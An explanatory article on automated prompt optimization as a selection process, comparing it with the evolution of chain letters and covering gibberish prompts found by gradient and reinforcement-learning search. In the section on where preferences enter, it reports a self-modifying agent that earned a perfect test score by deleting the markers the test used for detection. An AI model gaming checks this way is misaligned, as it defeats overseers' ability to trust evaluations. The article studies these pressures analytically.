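# Selection pressures on prompts written and evolved by language models

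## How automated prompt optimization works

Automated prompt optimization uses a program, usually with the help of a language model, to write and revise the instructions in prompts. A prompt is the text that a language model receives before or together with an input, and it normally contains an instruction describing the task and sometimes a few worked examples. Small changes to this text can change the answers a good deal. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, mentions that reordering the sentences of a prompt can lead to different results. Writing prompts by hand therefore takes many rounds of trial and error, and people tend to try only the phrasings that occur to them. Automated methods leave the trial and error to a program.

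### A small example

Suppose a shop wants to send each customer message to the right team. Someone writes the instruction "Decide whether this message is about billing, delivery, returns or account access." This is the seed prompt, the instruction from which an optimization run starts. The target model is the language model that reads the instruction along with each message and names a topic. A second model, the optimizer model, writes alternative versions of the instruction, guided by its own instruction, the meta-prompt. An evaluator then scores each version. The shop's evaluator compares the target model's answers with labels that staff gave some old messages by hand, and a version's score is the share that match. Where a task has no single right answer, the evaluator may be a test suite, a learned scoring model, or a language model acting as judge.

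Even here, the score depends on answer format as well as correct sorting. In one of the textbook's examples, a model asked to classify a complaint about slow restaurant service correctly answers with a whole sentence stating that the text is negative, and another program then has to extract the label. If the shop's answer key accepts only the bare word "billing", a target model that replies "This message is about billing" gets no credit for a message it has sorted correctly. An optimizer model that adds "Reply with one word" to the prompt might then raise the score by many points without improving the sorting at all. The shop may be happy with that, since its software needs the bare word, but it can't tell from the score alone that the gain came from the answer format.

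### The loop

Methods differ in their details, but most of them share a skeleton. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, a survey of the field, divide it into initialization, evaluation, selection and update, and termination. Applied to the shop, with the data handling that careful studies add, it runs as follows:

1. The shop supplies the seed prompt and divides its labelled messages into a training set, a validation set and a held-out test set.
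2. The target model sorts the training messages under the current prompt, and the evaluator marks the answers.
3. The optimizer model receives the current prompt, often together with the messages that the target model got wrong, and writes several new versions.
4. The evaluator scores the new versions on the validation messages. The program keeps the best and discards the rest.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out or the score stops rising.
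6. The target model sorts the held-out messages under the final prompt, and the shop takes that score as its estimate of how good the prompt is.

Step 3 varies most between methods. An optimizer model can paraphrase an existing prompt or merge two of them. It can also guess an instruction from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Many recent methods use reflection, a step in which a model reads the failures and describes what to change in the prompt.

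A completed run does not guarantee a better prompt. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, ran this loop on six datasets, from school arithmetic to fact checking, with the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini as both target and optimizer. They gave the optimizer 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples, split evenly between training and validation, and allowed three rounds. On 200 separate test questions per dataset, the unoptimized prompts averaged 74.5% correct, and the optimized ones averaged between 74.0% and 74.25%. The largest gain was on a dataset of spatial reasoning puzzles, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.0%, a difference of five questions. This was a weak trial because it used only three rounds and a small model from 2024. The researchers also had to reconstruct a published method whose code they could not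 obtain, so the result is only limited evidence about stronger optimizers.

### What the search maximizes

The aim has a compact mathematical form. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state it for systems that may contain several prompts and whose model weights may also change. For a single prompt and a fixed target model it reduces to

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[\,s(M(x;p),\,y)\,\big]$$

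Here $x$ is a message, $y$ is its correct topic, and $M(x;p)$ is the target model's answer to $x$ under the prompt $p$. The function $s$ gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $T$ is the task distribution, which covers all the messages the shop might receive, with each kind weighted by how often it turns up. The best prompt $p^{*}$ has the highest average score over $T$.

Nobody can compute that average. $T$ includes the messages that customers will send next month. Labels cost staff time, and every trial costs a call to the target model, so that twenty candidate prompts on fifty messages already need a thousand calls in a single round. Agrawal and colleagues accordingly add a budget to the problem, a cap on the number of times the system may run and receive a score. What the program actually maximizes is an estimate from $n$ labelled examples:

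$$\hat{S}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(M(x_i;p),\,y_i)$$

The gap between the estimate and the true average makes overfitting possible. A prompt overfits when it scores well on the examples used to select it without doing better on new ones.

*Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) describes how methods that revise a prompt after a single wrong answer can make it too specific to that example. Suppose the target model files "My parcel came but you charged me twice" under delivery, and the optimizer model adds a rule that any message mentioning a charge belongs to billing. The rule corrects this error but misfiles a message from a customer who asks how to send back a jacket and whether there is a charge for postage.

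Overfitting can also happen by luck, even when the prompt contains no bad rule. If a prompt is right on 80% of all messages, its score on a sample of fifty has a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, so scores of 74% or 86% are unremarkable. A program that compares many candidates and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that was lucky on those fifty messages. The chosen prompt's validation score is therefore biased upward and can't serve as the final result. The held-out messages played no part in the choice, so the score on them doesn't have this bias, provided that nobody revises the prompt after seeing it.

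### Variation, inheritance and survival

Many of these methods borrow their vocabulary from biology, and the principles behind it can apply to things that aren't alive. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, different individuals survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness passes from parents to offspring. None of these mentions genes or even life. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he also offers his own reformulations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, starts from the premise that evolution can run in a computer wherever replication, variation and selection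 occur together.

The loop meets each condition. Prompts vary because the optimizer model writes several versions of an instruction. They differ in survival because the program keeps those with high scores and drops those with low scores. Inheritance occurs because the optimizer model is given the parent prompt, so the new version keeps much of the old wording and, with it, much of the old performance.

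Inheritance is the condition for evolution most likely to be missing. If the optimizer model writes fifty instructions from the task description and the program returns the best one, this is selection without evolution, because no candidate descends from another. Small advantages or distortions can accumulate only when each round's prompts are based on the survivors of the last.

Mutations in nature are undirected, whereas an optimizer model reads a list of errors and proposes changes meant to fix them. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on whether AI systems will evolve selfish traits, argue that evolution comes in degrees and becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. Directed change can also be much faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, simulate a population after its environment shifts and count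 the generations it takes to recover 99% of the resulting loss in growth. Selection alone takes about 145 generations, selection plus learning that offspring inherit takes 22, and a population that also searches for better variants of itself takes about 6. The numbers depend on the settings of a very simple model with two possible actions, but the ordering holds whenever learning is effective enough.

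### Breeders and natural selection

Lehman and colleagues point out that an engineer who writes a fitness function, an automatic measure of how good each candidate is, does the same job as a horse breeder choosing which animals to mate, and that selection then reflects a human goal. Digital evolution can also run without a fitness function. In some experiments, programs compete for processor time or for storage space in which to copy themselves, and those that copy themselves well become common. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same distinction between evolutionary algorithms, which undergo artificial selection, and self-replicating programs, which undergo natural selection. Chain letters, which people copied because of the promises and threats in them, are in the same category as self-replicating programs.

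Prompt optimization works like breeding. In the shop's run, the optimizer copies a prompt only if the evaluator scores it well, so the shop's choice of evaluator affects which prompts survive. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility as easily as for strength, so fierce competition need not produce selfish traits. Boudry repeats the point in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

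The essay responds to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher who draw nearly the same distinction but are more worried. Their paper *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which control erodes. It counts evolutionary prompt search among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. They don't think breeding is safe either, because, as *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues, evaluators of complex systems can test only outward behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures.

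That argument concerns whole AI systems. It applies less strongly to prompts, because staff can read a prompt of a page or two before they use it. It still applies to some extent, because reading an instruction is a poor way to predict how a target model will handle the occasional message unlike any in the labelled set.

A breeder's control also depends on the accuracy of the breeder's measure. Lo and Zhao extend their model to an evaluator with a slightly wrong target. The population's searching members approach the wrong target exactly as fast as they would the right one, and generating more variants gets them there sooner. Measured progress looks excellent throughout. In the model, the population as a whole does recover, but only because a separate group already behaves correctly and out-reproduces the others on real outcomes. The smaller the evaluator's error, the longer this recovery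 takes. The shop's loop has no such group, so if its answer key is wrong, the correction has to come from outside, perhaps from a delivery team that keeps receiving billing complaints.

### Where a preference can enter

A selection pressure is a consistent tendency of the scoring to keep prompts with some property and discard those without it. Some regularities in optimized prompts have other causes. A preference can enter the loop in three places: the optimizer model's writing habits, the evaluator, and the rule for keeping candidates.

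The optimizer model's writing habits shape candidate prompts before any are scored. Agrawal and colleagues print a seed prompt next to its optimized version, for a system that answers questions by searching documents in two steps. The seed is one line, while the optimized version has headings, bulleted lessons and a section of practical strategy. Some of this is plainly useful, such as the advice to search for a wider region when the first document covers only one parish. The headings are harder to judge. If every candidate has headings, the evaluator never compares versions with and without them, and the layout spreads because the optimizer model writes that way. The meta-prompt also shapes the candidates. Krazius and colleagues told their optimizer model to preserve the task and the output format, and Cui and colleagues reproduce a meta-prompt that asks for a new version with "the same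 semantic meaning and intentions".

The most obvious source of selection pressure is the evaluator. An answer key that accepts only bare labels favours instructions about format, and a judge may favour a particular style of answer. When a candidate raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better, researchers call this reward hacking. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One descendant earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test used to detect it.

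The rule for keeping candidates gets less attention. In *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), the program returns the prompt with the highest measured validation score, a common choice. Under that rule, a prompt three times as long wins if it gets one more message right. Agrawal and colleagues admit a revision to the pool only if it beats its parent on a small batch of examples, so a shorter, clearer version with an equal score is rejected. Their method also picks parents from among the prompts that do best on individual examples, which preserves variety but allows a prompt with a mediocre average score to be chosen because it does well on a few examples.

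Such a loop raises the questions of what selection favours besides correct answers and whether repeated rewriting makes the prompt drift from the original task. In the shop's case, suppose the seed prompt also told the target model to answer "unclear" when a message fits none of the four topics, but none of the labelled messages is of that kind. If the optimizer model dropped that line while tidying up, no score would fall, including the held-out one, but a customer who wrote about something else could be sent to the billing team.

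## Chain letters and memes: text selected for being copied

A chain letter contains an instruction to copy it and send the copies to others. Each recipient copies the letter or throws it away, so the wordings that become common are the ones that recipients copied most. In prompt optimization, by contrast, an evaluator scores the text. Chain letters are unusually well documented. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) traces their history through more than 900 dated texts, which VanArsdale began collecting in 1973 and later put online. Most of them are luck letters, with a promise of good fortune for people who send copies on and a threat of misfortune for people who don't. VanArsdale estimates that Americans received at least 2.2 billion luck letters between 1970 and 2000.

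### Dawkins's argument

The idea that such texts evolve comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In his account, natural selection acts on replicators, which are things, such as genes, whose own features affect how often they are copied. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) proposed that tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots are replicators too, and coined the word "meme" for them. People pass memes on by imitation. A meme does well if it lasts and people copy it often and accurately.

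A meme could become common without doing its carriers any good. A gene can spread by helping the body that carries it, but a virus spreads by using the cell's copying machinery, whatever that does to the cell. Dawkins quoted with approval his colleague N. K. Humphrey, who compared memes to viruses in this way and held that a fertile meme planted in someone's mind turns the brain into a vehicle for spreading the meme. *Viruses of the Mind* (Dawkins, 1991) took the comparison further.

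Chain letters are a clearer example than most of text selected for being copied, because they exist on paper and anyone can compare the copies. *The 'St Jude' mind virus* (Goodenough and Dawkins, 1994), a letter to *Nature*, discussed a luck letter that had reached Goodenough in Vermont that March. Dawkins used chain letters again in *River Out of Eden* (1995) to explain natural selection, but was careful about the limits of the analogy. VanArsdale quotes him as writing that people launch the letters and that "the changes in their wording arise in the heads of humans".

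### The parts of a luck letter

Goodenough's letter belongs to the family of chain letters that was most common in the United States from the late 1970s. These letters are about 350 words long, and most of their sentences have an identifiable effect on whether a reader sends copies.

Early on, the letter promises that good luck will arrive in the mail within four days. The sender gives up nothing by promising this, and among millions of recipients some are bound to have a good week. A reader waiting for news of a job or a lottery draw has a particular reason not to risk ignoring the letter.

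Most of the threat comes from the testimonials, short stories about earlier recipients. An office employee forgets the letter, loses his job, finds the letter again, sends twenty copies and gets a better job. Dolan Fairchild throws his away in disbelief and dies nine days later. VanArsdale sorts such stories by their plot. In some, a person receives the letter and wins money. In others, a person wins money but loses it after failing to send copies, or loses something first and recovers it by copying late. Different plots work on different readers. The story of the office employee, for example, gives someone who missed the deadline and then had an accident a reason to send copies after all. Some of the stories may be true. Using the ordinary American death rate and a guess of 1.5 billion letters discarded over 25 years, VanArsdale calculates that about 36,000 people died on exactly the ninth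 day after throwing one away.

A higher quota brings more copies from each reader who obeys, but more readers give up. The letters of 1906 required nine copies, and those of the late 1920s required four or five. In 1959 the quota in the main line jumped to twenty, in the same letter that introduced that line's first story of a death. VanArsdale suspects that another high quota began by accident in Latin America, when "24 hours" turned into "24 copies", and that the mistake survived once photocopiers made 24 copies easy. He has found no letter that threatens readers for sending too few copies, so a reluctant reader can compromise by sending three.

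The deadline, 96 hours in the later letters, keeps readers from putting off the copying until their fear has faded. It seems to have worked. Recipients of one letter wrote on it the dates they received it, and the 72 dates between August 1979 and December 1980 were seven days apart on average, which is four days to make the copies and three in the post.

Other sentences help keep the text legible. By the 1980s almost everyone photocopied luck letters, which become unreadable after fifteen or more generations of copying. In 1988 a new story appeared about a young woman in California whose letter was faded and barely legible. She put off retyping it, had expensive car repairs, finally retyped it and got a new car. From then on, every letter in the archive with the same title as the first one to carry this story includes it, except for copies with deletions. The story may have lasted because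 it encouraged people to type fresh copies. VanArsdale also considers another explanation, that car trouble is common and always seems like bad luck.

Evidence for the effect of any single part is mostly indirect. Around 1981 somebody cut Fairchild's death from one line of letters, probably because it seemed cruel. That line disappeared from the archive within about two years, as one would expect if the threat helped the letters get copied. But letters with two attractive new titles appeared at the same time and may have displaced it.

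### How a better-copied variant takes over

VanArsdale's own example shows how small an advantage can be. Suppose that out of every 100 people who receive variant A, five send twenty copies each and the rest send none. Each batch of 100 letters produces 100 more, and circulation is steady. Variant B has an extra sentence that persuades one more person in 100, so 100 letters produce 120. If $R_A = 1.0$ and $R_B = 1.2$ are the numbers of new letters per letter received, and a generation takes a week, then after $t$ weeks

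$$\frac{B_t}{A_t} = \frac{B_0}{A_0}\left(\frac{R_B}{R_A}\right)^{t}$$

VanArsdale puts the normal circulation of luck letters at about 1.3 million. If B starts with twenty copies, it is outnumbered 65,000 to one. The two variants become equally common after $\ln 65{,}000 / \ln 1.2 \approx 61$ weeks, and B makes up 99% of the letters 25 weeks later, less than two years after somebody typed the sentence. The formula still holds when people tire of luck letters, provided that both variants lose readers in the same proportion.

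This calculation ignores luck at the start. *This Is No Joke* (Burkardt, 1994), an essay by another collector, suggests that most chain letters die out before they reach a critical number. In the example, a single B letter has a 94% chance of producing no copies. The probability $q$ that its line eventually dies out satisfies $q = 0.94 + 0.06\,q^{20}$, which gives $q \approx 0.98$. For twenty starting letters the probability is $q^{20}$, about 0.67. So a variant with a 20% advantage still disappears about two times out of three, even though it would take over the country if it became established.

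Nobody has measured how many recipients obeyed any particular letter, so the one extra person in 100 is an illustration, but the speed is realistic. In 1979 some luck letters began to end with the words "Do not send money. Please do not ignore this. It works." None of the 23 comparable letters in the archive from 1974 to 1977 has this postscript. Three of the seven from 1978 and 1979 have it, and so do all 160 from 1980 onwards, though a few have lost part of it. The earliest surviving letter with the postscript also adds a condition to the promise of luck, "provided you in turn send it back out", and VanArsdale can't say which of the two additions did more to get the letter copied.

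When people copy a successful letter, they also copy the parts that didn't help it spread. In many letters of the 1990s, a man named Gene Welch loses his wife 51 days after receiving the letter, while older copies say six days. VanArsdale thinks a typist misread a faint "six". The mistake became common because it happened on a letter that already had the story of the new car. He calls text that spreads this way a rider. A phrase can therefore be on nearly every surviving copy without ever having persuaded anyone to copy the letter.

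### Thirty-three letters and a family tree

If the letters descend from one another, it should be possible to work out their genealogy from the texts alone. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tried this with 33 English-language letters that the physicist Charles Bennett collected between 1980 and 1995. The texts are available on *Chain Letters Home Page* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 1999). Few of the letters are dated, because the project began as a hobby. The 33 letters have 15 titles and 25 different names for the supposed original author.

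The researchers first tried a standard method from genetics that lines up matching passages in the same order. Two letters with rearranged sentences defeated it. When the researchers left those two out, the method grouped three letters together mainly because all three were short and so had few differences to count. They then devised a measure based on file compression. A compression program shrinks a file by finding repetition. If two letters share most of their text, the program can compress them together into a file hardly larger than one of them alone. Writing $C(A)$ for the compressed size of letter $A$, and $AB$ for the two letters joined end to end, the relatedness is

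$$r(A,B) = \frac{C(A) + C(B) - C(AB)}{C(AB)}$$

If two letters compress to 800 bytes each alone and to 1,000 bytes together, their relatedness is 0.6. Unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones about 1, whatever their length. The researchers ran GenCompress, a program designed for DNA, on every pair of letters and gave the resulting table to software that builds family trees. Their main manual decision was to place the root near one of the oldest letters.

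In the resulting tree, letters that share a distinctive change nearly always sit on the same branch. At one fork, the title becomes "With love all things are possible", the letter's origin moves from the Netherlands to New England, and General Welch becomes Gene Welch. At a later fork, $70,000 becomes $470,000 and the name of St. Jude appears. The rate of change also varies within a letter, as it does within a genome. The parts needed for further copying hardly change, the misfortunes change more, and unfamiliar names change most. One reader told Bennett and colleagues that a friend had seen "Gene Wall" in her copy where he remembered "General Walsh", and had declared the letter a fake.

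Bennett and colleagues also found signs that text had moved between branches. Letter 28 is grouped with the $470,000 letters, but it has $70,000 and "Gen. Welch", both typical of much older letters, and it lacks the change to 51 days that its close relatives share. They conclude that somebody had two letters at hand while composing it or a close relative. A typist could have dropped the 4 from $470,000 or the last letter of "Gene" by accident, so either of those differences alone is weak evidence, but all three together are harder to explain that way. Such mixing looks ordinary in VanArsdale's larger collection, where he identifies at least five separate occasions in the 1990s when somebody combined the two most popular titles on one letter.

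He also checked the tree against his archive and found it impressively accurate for closely related letters but probably wrong about one major branch. The tree shows the title "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter and make magic" descending from the "With love" title. But the archive contains untitled letters from 1983 that are otherwise almost identical to both, so each title was probably added to an untitled letter. The compression measure is also poorly suited to this comparison, because the "Kiss" title is longer and so makes a letter look more distant from its untitled parent than the "With love" title does, even if somebody added both on the same day.

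*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, raises a more basic objection. Two letters can resemble each other because both kept an old wording that a third letter changed, which is not evidence that they are closely related. Compression counts this resemblance along with every other kind. When the blog's writer drew the same data as a diagram whose branches can merge, it looked more like a net than a tree.

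Textual scholars have faced these difficulties for much longer. In *Phylomemetics*, Howe and Windram (2011) describe the use of tree-building programs on medieval manuscripts, where scribes sometimes worked from two sources at once. They propose the name "phylomemetics" for this kind of analysis of anything other than genes. It requires that things replicate with changes and that later copies reliably keep those changes. To test the programs, experimenters had volunteers copy a text by hand in a fixed sequence, and analysts who didn't know the sequence generally recovered it.

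### Copying or reconstruction

The most damaging objection to memes is that people mostly don't copy ideas. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued this in 2000, and the anthropologists Scott Atran and Maurice Bloch made related criticisms. In Sperber's view, a listener usually picks up a few cues and builds the rest from what he or she already knows. If people in a line each redraw a five-pointed star from a glimpse of the previous person's drawing, the last star will look as good as the first. Everyone recognizes a star and draws one, so very little passes from drawing to drawing. A meaningless scribble passed down the same line would soon be unrecognizable. If most culture works as the stars do, its stability needs a psychological explanation, and selection among copies explains much less than Dawkins supposed.

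Burkardt remembers a classroom whispering game that shows the effect. "Noel's coming around" had become "No elves are coming to town" by the end of the line. The message changed almost completely, but into something a child might plausibly say.

Most of this objection does not apply to written chain letters, which Sperber himself counted among the few real memes. A photocopier reproduces a letter without understanding it, and typists also copied faithfully. VanArsdale took ten details of wording introduced by about 1983, some as slight as "copy" in place of "chain", and could still identify most of them in letters from 1998.

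Even here, though, people reconstructed what they couldn't read. The man who dies after nine days was named Zarin Berrachille in 1973, then Barrachilli, Nairchild and many other names. Around 1983 he became Fairchild, and his surname stopped changing because a typist faced with a smudged "Fairch" could guess the rest. His first name was harder to guess and kept changing. VanArsdale calls this self-correcting text, and thinks it protects a phrase from corruption without making anyone more likely to send the letter. Bennett and colleagues similarly noticed that when "lost his life" became "lost his wife", "before his death" became "before her death" in the same letters. They compare this to paired mutations in biology, but a typist who understood the sentence could have made both changes at once.

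The evidence from chain letters supports a fairly narrow claim, that short written texts can evolve by selection when people copy them almost word for word. It gives little support to Blackmore's use of memes, in *The Power of the Meme Meme*, to explain the size of the human brain and the existence of the self. Percival objects in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?* that Dawkins, in treating religious belief as an infection, plays down how much truth and logic affect which theories survive. People can give reasons for and against a theory, but almost nobody defended luck letters with reasons, which is partly why they are such a clear example of selection.

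### What to expect of text that readers pass on

The model applies wherever readers decide whether to pass a text on, the wording affects their decision, and the copies keep most of the wording. It shouldn't matter whether the readers are people or AI agents handing instructions to one another. Under these conditions, phrases that make readers more likely to pass the text on tend to accumulate, whether or not they are true or useful to anyone. This can happen without anyone intending it. VanArsdale finds that most successful changes to luck letters were deliberate, but that their writers often didn't foresee why they would work.

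The model doesn't predict threats in particular. Burkardt describes a cookie recipe that travelled with a story about a department store charging a customer $250 for it. It carried no threat of bad luck, and people passed it on because they enjoyed the story. Smithsonian Magazine describes a more recent recipe exchange whose only pressure is a mild remark that people seldom drop out. In 1990 a gentle luck letter with a quota of five spread among American executives and celebrities, who attached copies of the covering notes they had received. VanArsdale thinks the real attraction was being seen among such people.

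The text that spreads therefore changes with its readers and with the effort and expense of copying. Lists of previous senders, which many luck letters had carried for decades, vanished in the late 1970s, probably because updating a list is a nuisance for someone using a photocopier. When the letters moved to email, the quota soon fell from twenty to ten. Circulation of the paper versions then collapsed. VanArsdale collected twenty letters of the main type from 1996, nine from 1997 and one from 1998. He was searching less by then, but he believes he would have found many more if they had still been common. The wording was much the same as in 1990, but recipients could now meet the obligation with a free email, or search for a line of the letter online and find out what it was.

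## Unreadable prompts found by direct search, 2020 to 2025

From 2020, researchers built several programs that search for prompts. Such a program can try any string on a target model, check the answers and keep the string if the score goes up. Nobody has to read the string, whereas people had to read luck letters before copying them, which kept the letters legible. Many of the prompts these programs found look like nonsense.

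Earlier automatic searches used only ordinary English. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) had language models fill gaps in factual sentences, and found that "Obama worked as a ___" might get a better answer than "Obama is a ___ by profession". They mined and paraphrased many such wordings and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual recall, from 31.1% to 39.6%.

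### Tokens and embeddings

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. OPT, a family of models from 2022, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and does all its later computation on those numbers. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, so an embedding is a bit like a position on a map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two.

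A program can search for the best sequence of tokens, called a discrete or hard prompt, or for the best numbers to give the model in place of tokens, called a soft prompt. Searching over tokens is difficult because OPT's vocabulary allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different five-token prompts, and a program can't move a little way from one token towards another to see whether that helps.

### Swapping one token at a time

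*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) made the discrete search practical. Its target models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in blanks. The program places the input first, then a few "trigger" tokens that are the same for every input, then a blank. In the shop's case, the input might be "My parcel came but you charged me twice", and the score would be the log-probability that the model fills the blank with "billing".

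To improve one trigger token, the program computes the gradient of the score at that position. The gradient lists how fast the score would rise or fall if each number in the embedding increased slightly. If $g$ is the gradient, $e_{\text{old}}$ the current token's embedding and $e_w$ the embedding of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the score is

$$\Delta \approx (e_w - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g$$

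Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The current token is "the", at (0.1, 0.3), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). For "invoice", at (1.2, 0.1), the estimate is 1.1 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.59, so replacing "the" with it would multiply the probability of "billing" by about 1.8. For "garden", at (0.2, 1.0), the estimate is −0.09. The program can rate every token in the vocabulary this way after one forward and one backward pass through the model.

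The estimate can be badly wrong, because slopes describe the effect of small changes and swapping a token is a large one. The program therefore uses it only to shortlist 10 to 100 tokens. It runs the target model with each of them on a separate batch of examples, keeps the best and repeats the process. Finally, it returns the prompt that did best on development data. This is a loop of variation, inheritance and selection in which each new prompt inherits every token but one.

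On a standard set of film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with the trigger "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", compared with 85.2% for the hand-written "this movie was". BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% with the hand-written prompt to 82.3% with one found by search. On LAMA, BERT scored 43.3% with prompts found by search, compared with 34.1% for the best single wordings from Jiang and colleagues.

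Some of the strings are obviously related to their task. For the position an athlete plays, the program found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but mostly about sport. The hand-written prompt, "plays in ___ position", doesn't mention sport. Other strings are harder to explain, such as RoBERTa's prompt for the instrument a musician plays, which included the word "Trump".

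On the factual questions, Shin and colleagues also barred the search from using proper nouns or any correct answer in the training data as triggers, because a prompt containing the most common answers could score well without drawing out any knowledge. When one label was much more common than the others, the prompts often just made that label more likely.

### Prompts with no words behind them

Two methods from 2021 replaced prompt tokens with trained vectors. Li and Liang's prefix tuning places these vectors in front of the input at every layer of the network. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified this by placing them only at the input layer. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, describes the idea as turning a discrete search problem into a continuous one.

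In prompt tuning, the program puts a short list of vectors $P$ in front of the embeddings of the input $X$. The target model's own weights stay fixed. For each batch of examples, the program computes the probability of the right answer $Y$ and then the gradient with respect to $P$. In its simplest form, the update is

$$P \leftarrow P + \eta\,\nabla_P \log \Pr(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take the same starting point as before, (0.1, 0.3), the same gradient and a step size of 0.3. The vector moves to (0.25, 0.24). No word has that embedding, and none needs to, because the model computes with any numbers it receives. Lester and colleagues repeated such steps 30,000 times, with a more elaborate rule for scaling each step. Prefix tuning makes the same kind of update to the vectors at every layer, so it has many more numbers to train.

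With the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, prompt tuning matched the accuracy of retraining all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. A soft prompt of five vectors for this model contains 20,480 trained numbers. However, a soft prompt works only with the model it was trained on, and training it requires access to that model's internals.

Lester and colleagues looked for the words closest to their trained vectors. The words nearest a single vector were often related in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Vectors trained on a set of yes-or-no questions had many neighbours like "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of those questions were on nature and science. However, the words didn't form an instruction when read in sequence.

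Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be thoroughly misleading. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks with GPT-2 and added a penalty for straying from a text of their choice:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual error on the task, $E(t)$ holds the embeddings of the chosen text $t$, $L$ is the length of $t$ in tokens, and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty. The 62 texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection.

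Averaged over the tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text with a word overlap of about 94%, and the prompts lost less than 2% of their accuracy. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of computer code. Pulling the vectors towards a true description of the task reduced accuracy by roughly 1.5%, about as much as pulling them towards an irrelevant sentence.

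Their explanation is that infinitely many points in the embedding space have the same nearest word, so they all translate back into the same text. The network still receives different numbers for each point, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large ones in its output. This fits the finding that the accuracy loss on one task shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

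Khashabi and colleagues showed that the words nearest a soft prompt are poor evidence of what the prompt does. They began each run at the embeddings of a chosen text and penalized movement away from it, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary prompt tuning ends up near misleading words. They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest the prompt could be a harmless job description even if the prompt disadvantages a minority group.

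### Gibberish from reinforcement learning

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) returned to real tokens but used no gradients from the target model, which companies often don't provide. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. A small language model, distilGPT-2, writes a prompt one token at a time, the target model performs the task with that prompt, and the program turns the target model's answers into a reward. Training changes only a small layer added to distilGPT-2, making well-rewarded choices more likely. The researchers then keep the prompt and discard the layer.

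Deng and colleagues rewarded the gap in probability between the correct label and the most probable wrong label, and multiplied the reward when the answer was right. If they had rewarded only the probability of the correct label, the search could have settled on prompts that push the target model towards one label whatever the input. With 16 labelled examples per class, their five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt, which performs poorly with so little data.

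They also used the method to turn negative reviews positive and positive ones negative, with a reward for keeping the content and matching the target tone. One learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The rewritten reviews were mostly grammatical, even though the prompt was not.

To test how making prompts more readable would affect performance, Deng and colleagues restricted the tokens that the small model could choose. The prompts' perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, fell from about 254,000 to 82. One of the restricted prompts read "I love my life (". The score for preserving content dropped from 72.1 to 52.4, and the overall scores also fell sharply.

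This experiment probably exaggerates how much performance is lost by requiring readable prompts. Three human-written templates for the same task averaged 64.2 on content, so better readable prompts existed than the restricted search found. The gibberish prompts still scored higher than those templates on a joint measure of content, tone and fluency, 61.4 against 53.4, but the gap is much smaller. The target model was also the largest GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and was not trained to follow instructions.

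These unreadable prompts often worked on models other than the one they were found on. A two-token prompt for film reviews found on the middle-sized RoBERTa scored 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on the large one. A prompt found on the large RoBERTa scored 90.7% there but 76.8% on the smallest. Prompts also transferred between RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, and GPT-2, which continues text.
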